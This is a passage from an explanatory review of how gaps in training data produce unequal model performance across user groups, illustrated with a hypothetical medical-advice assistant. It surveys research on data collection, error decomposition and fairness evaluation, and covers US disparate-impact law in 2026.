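| Artificial shifts | Alarm only | 52 | 185 | 68% | 2.6 |
| Artificial shifts | Full system | 0 | 58 | 82% | 21.2 |

The two systems detected the shifts at nearly the same time, after 22 and 20 steps on the tissue images, so faster detection cannot explain much of the difference. Handing difficult cases to people probably explains some of it. On the researchers' own cost measure, the full system scored about seven to eight times higher. The published figures have no error bars, so the small differences between the full system and its closest competitors are uncertain. On the tissue images, for instance, a method that adapted the model continuously reached 79% in the worst group,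 but its cost score was more than twice that of the full system.

### Results for subgroups

Of these seven studies, only Lamaakal and colleagues report subgroup results in their main findings. They give accuracy but don't say how long the alarm took for each group. Leong's Singlish prompts come closest to testing one community's way of writing, and the alarm took 32 to 94 prompts, depending on the classifier. But most of the Singlish prompts were harmful, so the test doesn't show what would happen if people who write harmless prompts in Singlish joined a service.

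The team can also apply the upper bound of Lamaakal and colleagues to each group separately if it labels a random sample from every group, but this soon requires many labels. Suppose the assistant's true error rate in a group is about 10% and the team wants to confirm that it is below 20%. With a standard bound, a single check at 95% confidence takes about 150 labels. Ten groups would need about 1,500 labels, and a group that sends ten messages a week would take 15 weeks to supply its share, even if someone labelled every message.

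## Trials of targeted data collection

Once a developer knows which kinds of input the training data lacks, the obvious remedy is to collect more of them. In the medical-advice example, the choice of messages matters far more than their number. For any group of users, the effective sample size (ESS) of the training set works out as

ESS = 1 / Σₖ (pₖ² / nₖ),

where pₖ is the share of the group's messages that are of kind k, and nₖ is the number of training examples of that kind. The table shows how different additions to the 10,000 training prompts would change group B's ESS.

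| Addition | Group B's ESS |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 575 |
| 1,000 prompts drawn like the old ones | 633 |
| 50 urgent, colloquial prompts | 1,049 |
| 1,000 random messages from group B | 2,806 |
| 1,000 urgent, colloquial prompts | 4,093 |
| 750 urgent, colloquial and 250 routine, colloquial prompts | 4,473 |

Reaching 4,093 would take about 61,000 prompts drawn like the old ones. The last row shows the best way to use 1,000 labels. One more example of kind k lowers the sum in the formula by about (pₖ/nₖ)², so the developer should always collect the kind with the highest density ratio. At first that means urgent, colloquial messages, but after the developer collects about 510 of them, routine, colloquial messages are just as scarce relative to group B's traffic.

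The calculation assumes that the right advice for the new messages would also be right for group B's messages. This may not be true of data from elsewhere.

### Filling patterns with the fewest examples

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* introduced maximal uncovered patterns and presented an early algorithm for deciding what to collect. With only two attributes and a threshold of 100, it is enough to collect 50 more urgent, colloquial messages. With more attributes, one example can help fill several gaps. If the data had too few messages from people over 80 and too few about allergies, a message from an 85-year-old about an allergy would count towards both.

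Finding the smallest set of examples that fills every gap is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The algorithm therefore greedily picks the combination of attribute values that matches the most unfilled patterns, crosses those patterns off and repeats. The number of combinations it picks exceeds the minimum by at most a logarithmic factor. Filling every pattern is usually too expensive, so an expert decides how fine the coverage should be.

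The researchers tried this on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,889 criminal defendants, using sex, age, race and marital status. At a threshold of 10, the dataset had 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which combined two attributes. To cover all plausible pairs of attribute values, the algorithm listed five kinds of people to add, such as widowed Hispanic people between 20 and 40.

The researchers also tested whether filling a gap improves predictions. They set aside 20 of the dataset's 100 Hispanic women for testing. They then trained a decision tree to predict reoffending, using everyone outside the group plus 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the remaining women. With none of the 80, the tree's accuracy on Hispanic women was below 50%. It rose as the researchers added more, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%, so a developer who checked only that figure would have seen no benefit.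 However, with only 20 women in the test set, each one changed the result by five percentage points, and the added women came from the same source as those in the test set.

The algorithm treats all gaps as equally important, although latent separation suggests that some groups need their own examples more than others. Other mixes can also work about as well as equal numbers from each group. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how the mix of four subgroups affects a linear classifier whose features are normally distributed. Equal shares gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the subgroups, but a tenth of the 117,649 mixes they examined reached at least 91.8%. They also derived a formula for the change in the mix that raises accuracy fastest, and from many starting mixes this change does not lead towards equal shares.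 A team can use the formula without training a series of pilot models, because it requires only estimates of how easily the features can be told apart. However, real data are much more complex than the formula assumes.

### Adding patients from other hospitals

Developers often can't collect more data from the source they care about and have to use what others have collected. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested how well this works with intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital, or up to 1,000 of that hospital's patients from a single ethnic group. They did this with logistic regression, boosted decision trees and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences.

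The same added data often helped one group and harmed another. At one hospital, adding data from any other hospital made logistic regression more accurate overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always less accurate for patients in the category "Other". Sometimes even adding more data from the same hospital lowered a group's accuracy.

Tan and colleagues then tested three plausible criteria for choosing a source: how much an addition raised the group's share of the training data, how many patients from the group it contained, and how similar those patients were to the group's patients at the target hospital. They measured similarity by training a classifier to tell the two sets of patients apart, much as a coverage monitor does. None of the criteria reliably predicted whether accuracy would improve. All three were informative about Black patients when the model was an LSTM, but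 this did not hold for other groups or models.

What did track the changes was the *mean discrepancy*, the gap between the share of a group for whom the model predicts the outcome and the share who actually have it. If a model predicts that 30% of a group will die and only 10% do, it must be wrong about at least 20% of them. In general,

accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy.

When added data reduced the discrepancy for a minority group, accuracy for that group tended to rise. This helps explain the failures, because adding patients from a hospital with a different death rate, for example, can make the model's predictions too high or too low. The discrepancy is of limited use for choosing data, because calculating it requires training a model with the added data and testing it on labelled patients from the target group, and a team with those labels could measure accuracy directly.

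The researchers also tried *recalibration*, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities so that, for instance, about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the outcome. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added hospital.

| Added hospital | Recalibrated | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | No | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
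| Best | Yes | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Median | No | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Median | Yes | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst | No | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst | Yes | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that well-chosen data combined with recalibration generally works best. The best cases support this for White and "Other" patients, but not for Black patients. With a badly chosen hospital, recalibration made things worse for both minority categories. One likely reason is that recalibration used only 200 patients, drawn from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data, so few of them were minority patients at the target hospital. The "best" hospital is the one that gave the best test results, so its gains partly reflect luck.

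Two earlier studies found similar problems. In *When More is Less* (2023), adding data from a second hospital lowered accuracy for the worst-off group in 43% of cases, even though the researchers tested the models at that hospital. The researchers attribute this to spurious correlations. If a disease is more common at one hospital, for example, a model can do well in training by recognising the hospital instead of the disease. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), co-written by two of the researchers behind the intensive-care study, added data from the three hospitals that its selection rule ranked highest. The accuracy gap between groups shrank from 33 points to 5 at one site but grew from 20 to 45 at another.

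### Why the hospital results do not refute the arithmetic

The ESS calculation counts messages of a particular kind, while the hospital studies counted members of an ethnic group. A thousand extra Black patients may include few with the combination of symptoms that the model handles badly.

The relation between features and outcome can also differ between hospitals, for example if they treat or record the same condition differently. Calculating the effective sample size (ESS) does not detect this conditional shift. With 50 labelled examples, an estimate of the assistant's error rate on urgent, colloquial messages could easily be off by 11 percentage points. Adding 1,000 labelled messages from a foreign health service would reduce the random error to about 2 points. But if 10% of the foreign labels were wrong for the assistant's users, those errors could shift the estimate by up to 9.5 points,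 and collecting more messages from the same service would not correct the shift.

The hospital studies are also too noisy to show that a group's share or number of patients never matters. One of the 12 hospitals had only 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven, and a single patient would change the group's accuracy by 14 points. Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis with three admission departments of a Boston hospital, but they calculated each correlation from only nine combinations of departments. Their results give developers more reason to distrust these rules than to conclude that the underlying quantities are irrelevant.

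A cautious developer would therefore add a small batch first, retrain the model and test it on labelled messages from the group the data is meant to help. The developer may also need to collect messages from that group for the test set.

### Finding examples that the model overlooks

If unlabelled traffic already contains suitable messages, the developer has to find them. *Active learning* uses a model to choose which examples people should label next. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) tested whether active learning finds groups missing from the first labelled examples.

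The task was to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. The researchers started with 50 such comments, all directed at Muslims, and 50 other comments. They then used each strategy to choose 100 more comments to label in each of ten rounds, and measured how well the final classifier recognised hate speech against other religions.

*Least-confidence sampling* chooses the comments the classifier is least sure about. *Discriminative active learning* (DAL) trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then chooses the unlabelled ones that look least like the labelled set. This second classifier is the same kind that estimates density ratios.

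| Strategy | Target comments chosen | Share from missing groups | Missing-group hate speech recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAL | 101 | 93% (94 comments) | 55% |
| Least confidence | 69 | 39% | 2% |

The missing groups made up 64% of the target comments available for selection, so least-confidence sampling under-represented them. Its final classifier did worse than one trained on randomly chosen comments, which recognised 17%. Silcock and Löwe explain that the first classifier labelled hate speech against other religions as harmless with high confidence. Least-confidence sampling selects comments whose labels are least certain, so it rarely selected those.

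DAL is not a general solution. Its classifier was still wrong about more than four in five of the comments it flagged. In a second task, which used news articles with sports as the missing topic, the classifiers trained with nearly every active learning strategy recognised about 90% of the sports articles, and DAL's classifier was less precise than the one trained with least-confidence sampling. Core-Set, another method that picks examples far from the labelled ones, did no better than random sampling on hate speech. The experiment used one small language model, and the test set contained only 63 hateful comments about the missing religions.

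Keyword searches can introduce the same bias. Silcock and Löwe mention that a search for "birth control" mostly finds news coverage of Catholic views on contraception. A search for "chest pain" would miss patients who use a slang term for it. The developer should also label some messages at random, because error rates calculated only from deliberately chosen messages can be badly biased. The usual statistical corrections work only if every message had a known, nonzero chance of being labeled.

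### Experiments on preferences

For preference data, the developer can also control what raters see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose generating two responses to the same prompt that differ in only one feature. They did not test this, but the reward from their UltraFeedback experiment can illustrate it. Suppose real raters gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following a weight of ¾, and chose with the probabilities of the standard reward model. They would prefer a response that was one point more truthful 56% of the time, and one that was one point better at following instructions 68% of the time. The developer could calculate the two weights from these percentages, no matter how strongly the two qualities are correlated in ordinary responses. With about 270 judgements of each kind, the developer would have an 80% chance of telling the two percentages apart.

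If raters were perfectly consistent, however, they would choose the better response every time, so the developer would learn only that both qualities matter and would still need mixed pairs to find the weights. The developer would also have to repeat the comparison for different kinds of prompt, because the value of a feature depends on the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that the comparisons should be balanced across groups of users. The approach depends on changing one feature at a time, which is hard when a shorter answer also leaves out information.

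They also propose asking raters to explain their preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* tested a method called ReCouPLe on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, so a reward model could learn the colour instead of the size. The reason given for each preference was that the cube was larger.

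ReCouPLe turns the reason into a direction in an embedding and splits the representation of the robot's behaviour into a part along that direction and a remainder. It trains the first part to explain the preference and penalises differences in the remainder. When the researchers swapped the colours, the reward model ranked 82% of pairs correctly in the picking task, compared with 60% for a model trained on the same two tasks without reasons. A simpler method using the same reasons reached only 62%. Training with four tasks instead of two reduced the gain for picking to about 7 points, and accuracy on a pulling task fell from 91% to 86%.

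Raters may not have to explain every choice, since accuracy on the picking task was still 78% with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs. In a separate set of tasks, ReCouPLe raised accuracy from 55% to 66% on a task it had never trained on, and a robot trained with its rewards succeeded up to twice as often on that task.

The reasons add an assumption that the data could not confirm, that size and not colour determines the preference, but they do not fill the gap in the data. The experiment generated these reasons automatically, so they were always relevant. People may give vague explanations or sincerely name a feature that did not affect their choice.

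### Synthetic examples

A developer can also generate the missing examples. In *Chameleon*, Erfanian, Jagadish and Asudeh (2024) did this for a collection of 756 photographs of faces that included only 40 Black, 19 Hispanic and 10 Middle Eastern people. They used DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator from 2022, to bring each of these groups up to 100. They kept a new image only if it resembled the existing photographs in an embedding and looked realistic to human judges. They generated 307 images for $4.91, and 231 passed both checks.

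The researchers trained a classifier to predict ethnicity with and without the new images and tested it on real photographs. They measured F1, which combines the share of a group's members that the classifier finds and the share of the people it assigns to that group who belong there.

| Group | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Hispanic | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.00 | 0.27 |
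| Overall | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The gains are large, but the scores after the repair are uncertain because there were so few real photographs of these groups. The added images also reduced overall performance. The embedding check may reject the images needed to fill a coverage gap, because it favours images that resemble existing data, and the existing data barely contains such cases.

For the medical-advice assistant, a language model could rewrite some of the 3,950 urgent, formal messages in colloquial language. The original labels would remain correct only if the rewriting preserved the medical content, so clinicians would have to check it. Someone would also have to remove failed attempts, such as the refusals among Leong's Singlish prompts. A model that has seen little of a group's slang may produce a caricature of it, so the assistant must be tested on real messages, even if most of the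 new training examples are synthetic.

### Cost, consent and restricting use

Generating an image for under two cents is cheap compared with finding and labelling real examples. To find 1,000 urgent, colloquial messages, staff would have to read about 3,600 random messages from group B, or about 200,000 from a source like the original training data. A good selection method reduces the reading, but clinicians still have to label the messages it finds.

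Targeted collection also means requesting personal data mainly from the people whom the system already serves worst. Patients who ask for medical advice have not necessarily agreed to let a company train a model on their messages. A hospital that cannot share individual records may still be able to share totals. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) presents a method for adapting a model using only each subgroup's size and averages. This is less intrusive, although the average of a very small subgroup can reveal a lot about its members. Averages also cannot show which advice is right for a particular urgent message.

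Sometimes it is better to restrict what the model does than to collect more data. After Google's photo software labelled a Black person a gorilla, the company banned the label. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* argues that adding enough training examples is a better solution, but that takes time, and a medical assistant can do serious harm in the meantime. A restriction makes sense when errors are dangerous and the developer lacks data with labels known to apply to the affected users.

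The assistant could pass every message it recognises as urgent and colloquial to a nurse. If each group sent 1,000 messages a week, the nurse would receive 20 from group A and 280 from group B. The restriction would treat the groups unequally, because group B would have to wait for a person much more often. But if patients agreed to that use, the nurse's answers could also serve as labels, giving the developer 1,000 labels in less than a month. The developer would still need to check a random sample of the other messages, because the assistant would not pass on emergencies it mistook for routine complaints.

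## When a gap between groups comes from missing data

A shortage of training examples can look like discrimination when someone compares groups of users. Suppose the medical-advice assistant correctly escalates 95% of urgent messages written in formal language and 50% of those written in colloquial language, regardless of which group sends them. About 7% of group A's urgent messages are colloquial, compared with 56% of group B's, so the assistant correctly escalates about 92% of group A's urgent messages overall and 70% of group B's.

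| Urgent messages | Escalated, group A | Escalated, group B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 95% | 95% | 1.00 |
| Colloquial | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| All | 92.0% | 69.8% | 0.76 |

Within each style of writing, the gap between the groups is zero. But out of every 1,000 messages from each group, the assistant misses 24 of group A's 300 emergencies and 151 of group B's 500. If group B is a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, this is *disparate impact*, which means a markedly worse outcome for that group under a rule that appears to treat everyone alike.

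The ratio of 0.76 is below the 80% threshold of the *four-fifths rule*, which US agencies have long used for hiring tests. Under the guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule covers employment, not medical advice, but it is a familiar benchmark.

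The rule is also crude. If the assistant escalated 57.5% of colloquial emergencies instead of 50%, the ratio would reach 0.80, but the assistant would still miss 26% of group B's emergencies and only 7.5% of group A's. The choice of denominator matters even more. The rule compares shares of all applicants, whereas the table counts only urgent messages. If the assistant never escalates routine messages, it escalates 27.6% of all messages from group A and 34.9% from group B. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is then 0.79, but now group A seems to be at a disadvantage because it has fewer emergencies.

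### Splitting a drop in performance into three parts

A real developer would not know in advance that wording caused the gap. It could also arise because the same words mean something different in group B, or because group B's messages are harder for anyone to judge. Breaking the results down by wording identifies the cause here only because someone thought to record the wording.

Cai and colleagues developed a method that doesn't depend on hand-picked categories. It compares two populations, such as training and deployment, and needs enough labels from each to evaluate the model, though not enough to train a new one. Let r₀(x) be the model's error rate on inputs x in the training population, measured on examples held out of training, and r₁(x) its error rate on the same inputs in deployment. These can be compared only on inputs that occur in both populations, so the method constructs a *shared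 distribution*,

s(x) ∝ p₀(x)p₁(x) / (p₀(x) + p₁(x)),

where p₀ and p₁ are the training and deployment densities. It is high where both densities are high and low where either is low. The rise in the error rate is then the sum of three differences:

- *Harder familiar cases:* the average of r₀ over the shared distribution, minus its average over the training distribution.
- *Changed relation:* the average of r₁ over the shared distribution, minus the average of r₀ over the shared distribution.
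- *Rare or new cases:* the average of r₁ over the deployment distribution, minus its average over the shared distribution.

Each part of the gap may need a different remedy. Reweighting the old data can help with familiar cases that are harder to predict. Fresh labels or new features can help where the relation between inputs and labels has changed, and collecting more examples can help where cases are rare or new.

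In the example, the assistant misses 5.6% of urgent messages in a test set with the same mix as the training data. The table breaks down the rise from that figure in percentage points.

| Part of the rise | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar cases | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Changed relation | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rare or new cases | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| Total (before rounding) | 2.4 | 24.6 |

Rare or new cases account for 21.4 points of the 22.2-point gap between the groups. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the line between these cases and harder familiar ones is somewhat arbitrary, because the shared distribution s could be defined differently. Making s proportional to the smaller of the two densities would change group B's figures only slightly, from 23.5 to 24.0 for rare or new cases and from 1.2 to 0.7 for harder familiar ones.

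The developer estimates the shared distribution by training a classifier to tell the two populations apart, as for a density ratio. The resulting weights vary much less than density ratios, because each training example's weight is proportional to p₁/(p₀ + p₁), which cannot exceed 1. Among urgent messages, a colloquial training example has a weight of 0.98 in the comparison with group B and a formal one has a weight of 0.31. Their density ratios are about 45 and 0.45, so a few colloquial examples would dominate an average weighted by density ratios.

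The drawback of this stability is that the method hardly checks whether the relation has changed for colloquial messages, because the shared distribution for group B is 96% formal. Suppose the assistant missed only 20% of colloquial emergencies in held-out training data but 50% in deployment, because the slang had acquired new meanings. The changed relation would then be the main cause of group B's errors, but the decomposition would attribute only 1.2 points to it and still attribute 23.5 to rare or new cases. A large figure for rare or new cases therefore shows where the model fails, but the developer needs other evidence to find out why.

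### Bias, variance and noise

One source of such evidence is how a group's error rate responds to more data. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into components with different causes:

error = noise + bias + variance.

*Noise* is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the recorded features. *Bias* is the extra error of the model's typical prediction. The typical prediction is the majority vote among versions of the model trained on different samples of the same size. *Variance* is the effect on error when individual versions depart from that vote. If the vote is wrong, departing from it can reduce the error, so variance then counts as negative. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

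If the difference is mainly in variance, collecting more examples may close the gap. A difference in bias suggests that the type of model fits one group better than the other, as a straight line might if one group's data followed a line and the other's followed a curve. A difference in noise means that the recorded features carry less information about one group. Chen and colleagues proved that in this case no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it receives additional information or does worse than the best predictor for at least one group. The assistant could get additional information by asking a follow-up question when a message is vague.

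Variance is the easiest component to estimate, because the developer can retrain the model on random resamples of the data. Noise and bias are hard to separate when there are many features. Chen and colleagues therefore also fit a learning curve to each group's error,

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training examples, α and β describe how quickly the error falls, and δ is what would remain with unlimited data. They warn that δ is often difficult to estimate from samples of realistic size.

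Suppose the assistant misses 60% of colloquial emergencies after training on 25 of them and 50% after training on 50. A curve with δ = 0 fits both results and predicts that 1,000 examples would reduce the misses to 23%. A curve with δ = 40% also fits both but predicts 40.5%. The developer would need miss rates at other training set sizes to know whether collecting more data is worthwhile.

Chen and colleagues tested the approach on three tasks, with varied results. One task was to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. The gap in false-negative rates between men and women shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. According to the fitted curves, gaps of about 4 percentage points in false-negative rates and 8 in false-positive rates would remain even with unlimited data. Estimated noise was higher for men than for women, which may explain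 part of the remaining gaps.

The gap was also wider among executives and managers than in other occupations. Among executives and managers, the model wrongly predicted a low income for 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Across all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. The researchers suggest that recording managerial jobs in more detail might help narrow the gap, because the existing categories may explain men's salaries better than women's.

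In a second model, which predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, the size of a group was a poor guide to its error rate. Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 71% for White patients. For a third model, which predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, the learning curves suggested that sampling more reviews of books written by the less represented gender could eliminate the gap, but this was an extrapolation, and the researchers did not collect the extra reviews.

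Human experts can provide another check on noise. If clinicians who read the same colloquial messages recognise nearly all the emergencies, the messages contain enough information and the assistant's errors are avoidable. In the triage study by Gourabathina and colleagues, rewording hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, which suggests that noise was not the main explanation.

### Gaps that remain with an ideal model

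A difference in noise between groups can produce a gap even if the training data is unlimited and perfectly representative. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) showed that the best possible model does not generally perform equally well across groups whose inputs differ. Suppose the best possible assistant is right about 99% of clear messages and 80% of vague ones. If 10% of one group's messages are vague and 40% of another's are, its accuracy is 97.1% for the first group and 91.4% for the second. Making the two figures equal would require lowering its accuracy for the first group.

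The researchers propose a weighted evaluation that controls for such differences. For each group, the developer compares two numbers:

T = (performance on the group) − (performance on everyone, weighted to resemble the group).

The weight of each case is proportional to the probability that a case with its features comes from the group. For group B, that probability is 44% for an urgent, formal message and 93% for an urgent, colloquial one. The assistant's unweighted escalation rate for all urgent messages is 78.1%, 8.3 points higher than its rate for group B. Weighting lowers the overall rate to 69.8%, which equals group B's rate, so T is zero.

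What to control for depends on how the groups differ. If the right answer for a given input is the same in every group and only the mix of inputs varies, controlling for the inputs removes the gap, as long as the model doesn't use group membership. If the groups differ only in how often a condition occurs, and cases look alike in every group, controlling for the true answer is enough. Neither works in general when the relation between input and answer also differs. A model that predicts as well as possible for each group should still show no gap after controlling for its risk score, because the same score means the same risk in every group.

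Pfohl and colleagues tried this on census data. When the task was to predict income, differences in the inputs explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups. They explained less when the task was to predict who had public health insurance. On that task, adding race or ethnicity as an input improved the models for nearly every group, which suggests that the recorded features predicted coverage differently in different groups. A shortage of data may also have contributed to the variation in the income task. For the small category "Other", adding race as an input to a single model for all groups did not fix its miscalibrated risk scores, but training a separate model for each group did. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, separate models raised both groups' error rates because each model had fewer examples to learn from.

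A model can have a T of zero and still perform badly. The assistant does, even though it misses half of all colloquial emergencies, because it misses them at the same rate in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues note that controlling for inputs cannot distinguish errors caused by underrepresentation from errors that even an ideal model would make. T can help rule out some explanations, but to find out whether missing data is the cause, a developer still needs learning curves, expert comparisons or a trial batch of new examples.

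### Comparing groups that hardly overlap

Reweighting one group to resemble another requires the groups to overlap, and a lack of overlap may be what caused the gap. In a sample of 1,000 messages from each group, group A sends 300 urgent messages, of which only 20 are colloquial, while group B sends 280 colloquial urgent messages. Reweighting group A's urgent messages to match group B's mix of wording leaves an effective sample size (ESS) of 61. With only 20 colloquial urgent messages from group A, the difference in the assistant's success on such messages has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, so the real gap could be large even if the measured gap is zero. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take more than 20,000 messages from each group.

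A subtler problem is that the weighted evaluation can understate a gap, because "everyone" includes the group itself. Suppose the assistant escalated all 20 of group A's colloquial emergencies but only half of group B's 280. The gap between people who write alike would be 50 points, but T for group B would be only −1.9 points, because 93% of the colloquial emergencies in the comparison are group B's own. If group A never wrote colloquially, the evaluation would compare group B's colloquial messages only with themselves. Pfohl and colleagues prove more generally that when groups share almost no inputs, controlling for inputs attributes any difference in performance to the inputs, whatever its real cause.

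The method of Cai and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing the groups only on shared cases, but it covers fewer of the cases that matter. If it were applied directly to the two groups, its shared distribution would be 83% formal, although 56% of group B's emergencies are colloquial. A developer should therefore report the adjusted gap together with the share of each group's messages that the comparison covers.

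### Searching for subgroups that nobody has named

All these methods need someone to specify the groups in advance. SHIFT, a test by Singh and colleagues, searches for the affected subgroups itself. It first checks whether any sufficiently large subgroup has had a large drop in performance, either because its mix of inputs changed or because the relation between input and outcome did. If so, it tests whether a change in just a few variables could explain the drop.

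The test uses part of the data to pick a suspicious subgroup and the rest to check it, to avoid flagging patterns that arise by chance. In simulations with 8,000 examples from each setting, SHIFT detected a changed relation in a small subgroup 56% of the time, compared with 26% for a standard test of independence and 6% for maximum mean discrepancy. It detected a changed mix of inputs 94% of the time, compared with 0% for the independence test and 46% for maximum mean discrepancy.

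One of the team's case studies shows why it is worth investigating a gap before paying to label thousands more patients. A model that predicted which patients would be readmitted had been moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average and by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new patients. The test pointed to the number of earlier emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected this data-processing error, the test no longer found a significant drop caused by a change in the mix of inputs.

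In another case, a model trained on census data from Nebraska was used to predict public health insurance in Louisiana. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup, using only the demographic variables the test had flagged, gave an AUC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining it for everyone. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is modest evidence for the targeted update.

SHIFT is poorly suited to finding a subgroup that is almost absent from the training data, because it tests only subgroups above the minimum size in both settings. Urgent, colloquial messages make up 0.5% of the assistant's training set, so with the 5% minimum from the researchers' simulations, SHIFT could find them only as part of a broader subgroup, such as all colloquial messages. Its second stage also keeps every explanation that it cannot reject, so a small sample can leave many possible explanations.

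### US disparate-impact law in late 2026

A gap with an innocent explanation may still be unlawful, depending on which law applies. In US employment, the main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. As amended in 1991, it makes employers liable if a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected class, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

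The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, not from Title VII itself. Under the guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for example by showing that its scores predict job performance, or another exception applies. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less impact. The 80% mark is a rule of thumb. Smaller differences can count if they are significant both statistically and practically, and larger ones may not count if they rest on small numbers. For example, if 18 of 20 applicants from one group passed a test and 14 of 20 from another did, the ratio would be 0.78, but the difference could easily be chance. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how Title VII might apply to hiring tools that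 use AI.

Federal policy has since turned against disparate-impact theory. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory from their civil-rights enforcement. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced that its Office of Legal Counsel had found the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. In the office's view, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. A passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) describes the proper role of disparate impact as an "evidentiary mechanism to smoke out intentional discrimination".

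Under the opinion, an employer would need to show only that a practice is reasonable or useful, or that it helps serve a valid business purpose. The people bringing the claim would have to show that the specific practice caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

The opinion did not change the statute. Epstein Becker Green notes that the opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. Private lawsuits and claims under state law remain possible, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

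The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the commission's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, and the EEOC said this would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan went to the White House for review in October. There were no reports of a final rule by early December.

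Other agencies have taken similar steps. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations on July 31, though agencies must still use job-related procedures (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*). The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact standard for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate-impact cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

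The data needed to measure gaps may also become scarcer. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending employers' reports on the demographic make-up of their workforce. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Commissioner Kotagal argued that disparate-impact analyses, validation studies and employers' self-assessments would still need such data, and Chair Lucas replied by citing the Justice Department's opinion.

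Critics of the new policy think disparate-impact law matters more now that software screens so many applicants. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law protects qualified workers of all backgrounds, because its test is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to such tools.

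### Does the explanation excuse the gap?

Disparate impact concerns effects, so a gap is not acceptable just because it comes from a lack of data. A patient in group B whose heart attack goes unrecognised is harmed even if the cause is a training set with too little slang. The explanation also would not have satisfied the 1978 guidelines, under which employers had to show that a procedure was valid. If anything, a shortage of examples is evidence that the assistant is less valid for people who write colloquially.

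Developers who look for the cause can reply that they need it to choose a remedy. If the assistant escalated every kind of message from group B more readily, it would send more of that group's routine complaints to emergency care and still miss ten of the 20 colloquial emergencies in every 1,000 messages from group A. Adding the missing kind of message to the training data could help everyone who writes that way. The diagnosis may also strengthen a complaint rather than weaken it. A developer who knows that an affordable batch of new examples would close most of the gap has a better alternative, which matters under both the 1978 guidelines and the Justice Department's opinion.

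A related objection is that wording may be a proxy for the group. If both groups send the same number of messages, 93% of colloquial emergencies come from group B, so comparing only people who write alike removes the difference that harms group B. Similarly, a minimum height for a job treats men and women of the same height identically but excludes more women. Height requirements appear in the guidelines as an example of a procedure that courts may have found unrelated to the job.

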